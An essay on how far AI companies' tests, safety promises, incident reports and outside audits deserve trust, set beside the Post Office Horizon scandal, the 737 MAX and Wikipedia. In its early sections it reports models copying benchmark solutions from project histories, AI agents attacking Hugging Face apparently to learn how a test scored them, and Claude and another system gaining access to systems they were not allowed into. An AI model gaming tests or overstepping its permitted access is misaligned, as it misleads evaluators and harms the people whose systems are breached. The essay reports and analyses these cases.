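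In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

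The models' training data also included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce exact details of some of the original problems or fixes. So a rising score partly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data.

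OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

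These figures imply, though OpenAI doesn't say so, that the best model passed some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken and nobody could pass them, the highest possible score would be 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so about a tenth of all the tasks must have been broken ones that it passed. Some hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so nobody can correct for them by adding a fixed number of points.

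Repeating the test did not expose any of this. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 while preparing its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. That was good evidence that OpenAI hadn't invented the numbers, but rerunning a flawed test gives the same flawed result. People who read the tasks learned more. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Someone quoted on the same page had audited every task, concluded that 15 to 24% were unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers without getting a reply.

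OpenAI ran both of its audits itself, and a company has a motive to discredit a test on which its progress has slowed. Its findings are still quite credible because it published examples that any programmer can look up, first noticed the leaked answers in its own models, and showed in the second audit that its own advice had been wrong.

### A promise to pause

A test can at best describe a system as it is now, but companies also make promises about what they will do with systems they haven't built yet. In September 2023 Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it promised to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

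The main reason, according to the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in binding the company unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the announcement would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

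The promise was always weaker than it sounded. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Few people seem to have paid much attention to the exception, which was in a footnote. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

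The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. In a follow-up, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he writes that people had relied on the old promises in important decisions. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic had issued four further versions by July.

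Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic admitted that it wouldn't pause alone. It could instead have kept the promise and fallen behind its rivals, or kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the overall danger. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have made more promises about things it still controlled, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

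Such policies have some value, although some critics call them worthless. Because the promise was in writing, outsiders could see exactly what had changed and when, whereas a company without a policy could have made the same decision without anyone knowing. But the episode shows that a policy is decent evidence of what a company currently plans to do and poor evidence of what it will do when keeping a promise goes against its interests, which is the only situation where a promise to pause matters.

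Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. One goal was to build an automated way to break through its own models' safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, but it had published the criterion in February, so outsiders could have detected a later switch to an easier one.

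The policy also makes a misleading report harder to sustain, because many people would have to keep quiet about it. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

### Who reported what in 2026

In June 2026 an AI company's system gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American health-insurance programme for older people. The company did not learn of this until August, and did not tell the government until 10 September.

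A legal deadline for reporting incidents can shorten only the second delay. The first depends on how closely a company monitors its own systems. Until August, this company could have sincerely said that it knew of no such access, so when a company reports no incidents, outsiders need to know how closely it was monitoring its systems.

The first evidence of what an AI company's systems have done sometimes comes from the victim. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company found on 20 July that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the same day that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published independent reports. METR, which tests advanced AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents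 had joined the attack. It judged that they had mainly been trying to work out how a test was scoring them, and less to steal the answers.

Outsiders can add most on judgements about motives. Once Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI could hardly deny the attack, but it still had an interest in how people understood it. METR would damage its own reputation by passing on a convenient explanation that later proved false. However, OpenAI may have influenced the outside accounts. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising a Reuters investigation, states that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the incident and removed non-public data. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions stayed the same. That is reassuring about the facts, but many readers take in little beyond a report's tone and emphasis.

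Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude broke into other people's systems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence that the model had bad goals. It later walked this back. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing the break-ins but plenty to gain from a harmless explanation for them, so the explanation in an admission like this needs separate support.

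### What makes an outside check independent?

**Who pays** matters because an evaluator who needs a company's money will hesitate to offend it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But companies do give it free access to their models, which it also needs for its other research, so it would lose something if they withdrew that access. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

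But Anthropic still picks the reviewers, with the approval of a trust that oversees it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

**Whoever chooses the questions** can decide a review's result before it starts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on chemical and biological weapons. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on AI that automates AI research. Such a review can be excellent within its limits, but a reader may take "independently reviewed" to cover everything the company does.

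**Access** determines whether evaluators can notice what a company left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had for its review of the February report: five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. It published its original review beside the updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed. In a pilot that also began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

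On 15 October Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a company of this size and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They will probably miss things, but an employee who wants to hide a problem can't be sure which documents they will read, so even partial access makes concealment riskier.

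**Control over publication** caused the most trouble. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar statement. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports and only removed confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

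Anthropic then announced three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may dispute publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the redactions on the grounds that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It argues that the best substitute for full publication is therefore to let trusted outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

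### A finding without its evidence

METR's report of 5 November 2026 shows how well that substitute works. Anthropic had given METR about eleven weeks of internal data and staff interviews, under an arrangement separate from the new embedded team. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI probably caused most of the increase. According to ETV Bharat, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

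This supports ranking outside evaluation above a company's own reports. The two covered many of the same issues within three months of each other, and the outside evaluators corrected the company. But METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR complained that the public now had to rely on its judgement more than METR considered ideal.

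Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything about how it makes progress, and McCandlish is the executive responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety policy. The main safeguard against such misuse is METR's right to object in public, which it exercised.

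A reader who can't see the evidence has to rely on METR to vouch for the company. In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, the philosophers Alfano and Huijts argue that if someone trusts the party doing the vouching on a subject, she has some reason to trust whomever it vouches for, though not a compelling one. She doesn't need to understand the evidence, but METR must stand to suffer if it is wrong. Redactions also make that less likely, because other experts can't find mistakes in an analysis they haven't seen.

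It is also not obvious that the finding went against Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, even if that alarms other people. The fact that the finding sounds like an admission is therefore only a weak reason to believe it.

The finding also bears on Anthropic's policy, which requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the published report is heavily redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's range for the speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's Ajeya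 Cotra thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. The range includes values well below two, so it doesn't establish whether progress has doubled in speed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### From a pledge to a duty

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. RBC-Ukraine notes that the accord gives no clear instructions for the reviews. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm, giving it one easy question and approving the report's text. More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking that auditors have full independence, broad access and protection against retaliation.

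The companies have so far gone beyond the accord to different degrees. Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access, while OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. If Congress passed it, a company could no longer end the arrangement whenever it disliked a report.

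State legislation, such as Illinois Senate Bill 315, can also turn a pledge into a duty with penalties. The same tests apply to any audit that a law requires. If the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls the published version, the law guarantees an audit but not that anyone will learn much from it. A federal law could override state ones. Calvin criticised Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would displace significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought some of the bill's provisions were good but doubted that it was clearly better than no bill. Amodei defended the company's record by pointing to costly decisions such as delaying a powerful model and supporting SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

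Companies already disclose some information because the law requires it. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information that developers are expected to provide anyway under SB 53 and a European code of practice. This makes the reports more reliable, since a false statement may now have legal consequences, but weaker evidence of Anthropic's goodwill. The legal duty also covers only what its wording specifies. Calvin objects that Anthropic's separate document for its legal obligations contains no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally.

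Anthropic's strictest duty to be accurate may come from financial law. It has filed the document that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public, and investors can sue over important false statements in it. The filing is therefore a good source on revenue and the business risks the company sees, but a much less direct one on whether Claude catches dangerous drug interactions.

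### How should an admission change one's trust?

In many of these cases, a company admits a fault, and people often respond by trusting it less, which is only partly right. Imagine 100 AI companies, 50 candid and 50 secretive. In each group, 25 companies have a serious fault this year. The candid companies disclose 80% of their faults, and the secretive ones disclose 20%.

Of the 50 companies with a fault, 20 candid ones and five secretive ones will admit it. A company that admits a fault therefore has an 80% chance of being candid, up from 50% before the admission. Of the 75 companies that say nothing, only 30 are candid and 25 are hiding a fault, so a silent competitor has a one-in-three chance of hiding one just as bad. After an admission, a user should rely less on the faulty system until someone has fixed and retested it, but should give more weight to the company's future reports.

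The calculation only holds if the company could have kept quiet. If somebody else has already exposed the fault, candid and secretive companies will both admit it, so the admission is not evidence of candour. OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face came after the victim's. Anthropic could hardly have hidden that it dropped its promise to pause, because the policy was public, although it could have explained the change less openly. OpenAI's retraction on SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence of candour, because the company could have kept quoting its scores. A company might also confess to small faults to earn a reputation for honesty, so an admission is stronger evidence when it does the company more harm.

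Companies can fairly complain that the public gives them poor incentives to admit faults. Suppose that admitting a fault costs a company $10 million in lost business, while hiding it costs $100 million if someone exposes it. A company that cares only about money will admit the fault if the chance of exposure is above 10%. If customers and politicians punish admissions more harshly, raising the cost to $30 million, the company will admit the fault only if the chance is above 30%. Anger at the admission rather than the fault can therefore leave the public knowing less. Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its policy, saying that a rule that penalised it for declaring a model dangerous also discouraged it from looking for dangers.

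Leniency alone won't solve this, because a company that expects no penalty has less reason to prevent faults. The public can instead make concealment costlier and more likely to fail through evaluators who have access and the right to publish. If these evaluators raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 40%, even the company that faces a $30 million loss is better off confessing.

Suppose the company behind the woman's chatbot announces that last month's version missed some interactions with blood-pressure drugs. She has good reason to recheck any answers she got that month, but little reason to switch to a rival chatbot whose maker has never published an error rate, unless an outsider has tested it on the same drugs.

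## When is reliance on an institution well placed?

When a company admits its faults, customers have something to judge it by, but most institutions are less open, and people doubt them as a result. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks rebuilding trust is the wrong aim, although politicians and executives often treat these doubts as a lack of trust that must be rebuilt.

### Trust in the trustworthy

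In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They trusted too much, and a campaign to raise trust would have produced more victims. Misplaced distrust also does harm. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mentions parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it was more dangerous than measles. She wants people to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, and she thinks they can do this only if they have evidence they can assess.

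That evidence is hard to get, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Honest institutions therefore need to make themselves recognisable. Alfano and Huijts call an institution *richly* trustworthy if it can also reliably signal what people can count on it for. If it can't, people who would benefit from relying on it have to guess.

O'Neill holds that systems of accountability, such as audits and inspections, should both give institutions a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whom to trust. A system can do the first without the second. For example, an audit might pressure a company into keeping honest accounts but produce a report that its customers can't understand.

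By 2002, British governments had spent about two decades tightening their control over schools, hospitals and police forces. O'Neill argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that the targets used for this often distorted the work. If one exam board sets easier papers, a school that wants a better ranking has a reason to choose it, even if the pupils learn less. A hospital that can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on certain procedures has a reason to do so, even when other patients need treatment more.

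O'Neill added that polls had recorded falling trust over the same years, which suggested to her that governments were using the wrong remedy. This argument is less persuasive than her examples of distorted work, which don't depend on polls. The new scrutiny may have uncovered real faults, in which case people were right to trust less. She also argues in the same lectures that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust.

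O'Neill recommends "intelligent accountability" instead of more targets. Institutions would explain their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. This is more expensive than a league table, and the public has to trust those people's judgement. She accepts the need for that trust, because every guarantee depends at some point on somebody's word.

### What transparency can't do

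Publishing everything may not remove the need for judges. O'Neill argues that deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't. A doctor who keeps her patients' records private, for example, isn't deceiving anyone. Openness can encourage deception, since an employer who knows that others will read a reference may write something bland and evasive. A large number of documents is also of little use to someone who can't tell which ones matter, and who would be better off with one specific claim that she can trace to its source and check.

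Even good information may not help people who have no power to act on it. *Trustworthy humans and machines*, by Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, argues that sick people often can't supervise their carers, so they depend on the carers' competence, honesty and goodwill. The paper adds that professional codes and a duty of care can encourage these qualities. That is true, but unless somebody can enforce a code on the patient's behalf, it is only one more promise the patient has to trust.

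Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks O'Neill underestimated the problem. O'Neill worried that experts who must justify themselves to the public would invent reasons that laypeople can follow. Nguyen adds that they may change what they do, acting only on reasons that laypeople can follow. His main example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads such as staff and offices. Donors found this measure sensible, so charities competed to cut overheads, and some cut so much that their work suffered.

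The argument also covers knowledge that comes from experience rather than training. Nguyen describes a university LGBTQ+ support group that had to justify its budget to administrators, most of whom weren't LGBTQ+. Much of the money was for a centre where students could feel safe. The administrators didn't see the centre's value and considered it discriminatory.

Nguyen still wants some transparency, because unexplained judgement can also conceal bias and corruption. He thinks transparency does more good than harm when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. He also distinguishes between opening an institution's work to the public and opening it to other experts, which interferes less with expert judgement. This makes his dilemma easier to manage, because a second pharmacist can assess a pharmacist's decision without reducing it to a score. But the second pharmacist has to be free to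 disagree, and in the two disasters described below, most of the people with the relevant knowledge worked for the organisation at fault.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that later became Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office expected them to make up any shortfall.

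Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, it recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The person at the counter could not reliably tell such an error from a theft or their own mistake.

Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls, which reached about £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself in court. He lost in 2007, and costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Many other sub-postmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had this problem. Suppose Horizon wrongly showed a shortfall at one branch in 200 each year. Each affected sub-postmaster would see only their own case, but there would be 70 cases a year across 14,000 branches, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu could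 see the pattern.

The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters itself, as private organisations in England may, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also received the money when sub-postmasters repaid losses that had never occurred. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew that Horizon had faults that a sub-postmaster couldn't have seen, but didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

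Counts of the victims differ. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) gives over 900 wrongful prosecutions, including cases brought by other bodies. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, put convictions at about 1,000. In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

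By 2010 the Post Office could point to hundreds of cases in which Horizon's figures had stood up in court. These convictions were hardly better evidence that the system worked than a single one would have been, though they could easily have been mistaken for a track record. Courts assumed that Horizon worked, and defendants didn't have the evidence to prove otherwise, so they would often have lost whether or not it was at fault. Some sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and their pleas then looked like further confirmation.

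Outsiders had to break this circle. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and a group of 555 eventually sued the Post Office. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that the original system was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others stood until May 2024, when Parliament passed an Act to overturn them, a few months after a television drama caused public outrage.

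The Post Office is still opposing three appeals over convictions that involved earlier software, two of them concerning a program called Capture, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs that Parliament should overturn the Capture convictions too, but he argues that the Post Office has to either concede or oppose each appeal, and that other evidence may support these particular convictions. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the chair of the board that advises on compensation responded by calling the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant" and suggested that the court could find independent help if it needed any. Railton may be right about the evidence, but an organisation that wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people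 is badly placed to vouch for it.

With the Post Office's support, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). In July 2026, critics complained that the department was reviewing those cases too slowly.

### The rule that the computer was right

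Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement. Since the change in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it may not have been. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the party relying on the record has to prove the computer was working only if somebody produces such evidence.

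Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. It also quotes the barrister Paul Marshall, who thinks the Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. At Dalmellington the sub-postmaster could see that something was wrong, but not that the software had caused it.

A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but needs evidence of a fault before anyone has to investigate one. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The old rule might not have saved the sub-postmasters either, because courts sometimes accepted the word of a witness who knew the machine, and the Post Office could have supplied one. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose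 evidence, which no rule about computers can prevent. It acknowledges, though, that a different rule could put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence. A prosecutor who had to show that the software was reliable would at least have to ask for its list of known faults.

The ministry asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message or photograph. If recorded evidence were covered too, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone works before they could show a jury a message. The ministry also excluded breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement.

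In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would abolish the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), prosecutors would have had to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister who promised that work was under way to bring the matter to its "logical conclusion".

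The presumption was still in force when the Lords debated a redrafted amendment on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, said that it clearly needed to be removed and that the government had had long enough to consider the question. Another peer complained that the "absurdity" of the presumption remained, and asked the minister to pursue the problem through the rules of both criminal and civil procedure.

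*Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law-reform charity JUSTICE, argues that AI makes reform more urgent. AI also makes reform harder to draft. The old rule tested whether a computer was operating properly, which is sensible for an accounting system that should never count a payment four times. But a language model can operate as its developers intended and still give a false answer. For AI evidence, a court would need to know how often the system is wrong on similar questions.

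### The regulator that borrowed its checkers

Aviation regulators rarely have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. America's Federal Aviation Administration therefore lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing equipped its 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS acted on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

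A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without properly informing some of the FAA officials who needed to know. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

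American airlines had an excellent safety record in the preceding decade under much the same system, so delegation alone doesn't explain the disaster. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and most of them want it to be safe. The arrangement is dangerous when they have to tell their employer something that would cost it a lot of money and the regulator has no other way to find out.

### Why Wikipedia works as well as it does

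Almost anyone can add a mistake to Wikipedia. In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent experts 42 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. The experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors in total. *Britannica* objected to the methods, partly because, it said, some reviewers had seen only extracts from its articles, but *Nature* stood by the results.

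For medicines, the details matter more than average accuracy. In 2008 Kevin Clauson and colleagues looked up 80 drug questions in Wikipedia. They found no factual errors, but they found answers to only 40% of the questions, compared with 82.5% in a professional database, and no answers to the questions about doses. In 2014 Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared Wikipedia's drug articles with pharmacology textbooks and found them 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete. The woman with the verapamil could therefore have read an article that contained no errors but left out the interaction.

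These studies don't establish a single accuracy rate for Wikipedia. They covered small sets of articles, mostly on scientific subjects, and editors have since changed the text. The number of errors also depends on whether omissions are included. The studies are better evidence that open editing can produce reliable articles than that any given article is reliable.

Open editing works because readers can see a page's earlier versions, discuss its faults in public and usually correct it themselves. In 2007 Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that Wikipedia's editors repaired 42% of damage almost immediately, though readers still saw damaged pages many millions of times. Subtler problems last longer. Thomas Hwang and colleagues looked at Wikipedia articles on drugs for which American regulators had issued new safety warnings. Editors had updated 41% within two weeks, but 36% still didn't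 mention the warning more than a year later. Articles on drugs for common diseases did better, presumably because more people read them.

Openness also fails if the editors stop being independent of one another. For about a decade, a group of nationalists controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and blocked people who challenged them. It had the same software and broadly the same rules as the English version, but fewer editors, who were less willing or able to overrule the group.

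### What separates the cases

| | Horizon | 737 MAX | English Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do errors surface? | Sub-postmasters saw shortfalls but not their cause | Pilots didn't know that MCAS existed | Readers can see every change, but may not notice what is missing |
| Do complaints reach someone able to act? | The helpline couldn't fix the software, and managers denied the fault | Some warnings stopped at managers with a schedule to meet | Usually the reader can correct the page |
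| Are the checkers independent? | The Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own cases | Boeing employees checked for the FAA | Mostly strangers with different views |
| Is correction quick? | About 20 years to the High Court judgment | Airlines kept flying the plane until after a second crash | Minutes for obvious vandalism, sometimes over a year for a drug warning |

An institution needs to do reasonably well on all four questions, because each step depends on the others. Castleton's 91 calls had no effect because they didn't reach anyone both able and willing to examine the software. Alfano and Huijts observe that an institution can respond to people's needs only if it learns of them, and that long chains of communication leave more room for noise and bias. A shorter chain wouldn't have helped Castleton if it had ended with a manager determined to defend Horizon. Independence probably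 mattered most in his case, since an independent investigator could have uncovered the faults and passed the complaints on.

These three cases are famous, and their differences look clearer in hindsight than they were. Many institutions that check their work privately are very reliable, and a quick correction can replace a true statement with a false one. Still, an outsider can answer the four questions more easily than they can judge whether an institution is good. For example, a customer can find out whether a company publishes its errors and what happened the last time someone reported one.

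The answers also depend on how easily users can notice an error. Users quickly noticed OpenAI's flattering update, but a missing drug warning would be harder to notice, like Horizon's phantom shortfalls, because each patient sees only her own case. To find such faults, outsiders need the access that the best audits provide.

### What opinion polls measure

Surveys of trust in AI companies measure something different. The public-relations firm Edelman asks people in 28 countries to rate, on a nine-point scale, how much they trust businesses in each industry "to do what is right", and counts the top four ratings as trust. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies fell by three percentage points going into 2026. China was one of the few countries where it rose. Trust was around 30 points lower in the US than in China, and the gap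 was even wider for AI companies. Jones attributes China's high figure to its tightly controlled information and limited free press. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise companies to a stranger, or may have had better experiences with technology.

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. The question is about governments, so someone who distrusts every AI company could still answer yes.

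YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. People may dislike a company and still trust it, as when they despise a bookmaker but expect it to pay out when they win. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) finds that distrust in Europe and America extends beyond the technology to the executives who promote it. In November 2026 YouGov asked Americans directly how trustworthy they rate the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026).

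O'Neill objects to the words "in general". She might trust her bank with her current account but not with her life savings, and a pollster forces her to average the two. Someone asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" must likewise average several people, and decide whether the question is about their honesty, competence or politics.

Even a perfectly worded poll can't show whether trust is well placed, because it doesn't measure who deserves it. Suppose five of ten AI companies are trustworthy. People in one country trust three of the good companies and three of the bad ones, while people in another trust all five good ones and one bad one. A poll would find that people trust 60% of the companies in both countries. If people in the second country then found out about the bad company and stopped trusting it, the figure would fall to 50%. The press would report a loss of trust, although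 people would now be trusting exactly the right companies.

Falling trust needn't reduce use, either. Suppose 40 of 100 people use a chatbot and 30 trust it, and a year later 60 use it and only 25 trust it. At least 35 people are then using a chatbot they don't trust, like the recent users who told Gallup they distrusted AI's health information. Edelman's researchers told Jones that trust drives the adoption of new systems, which is probably true for people who are free to choose and have something to lose.

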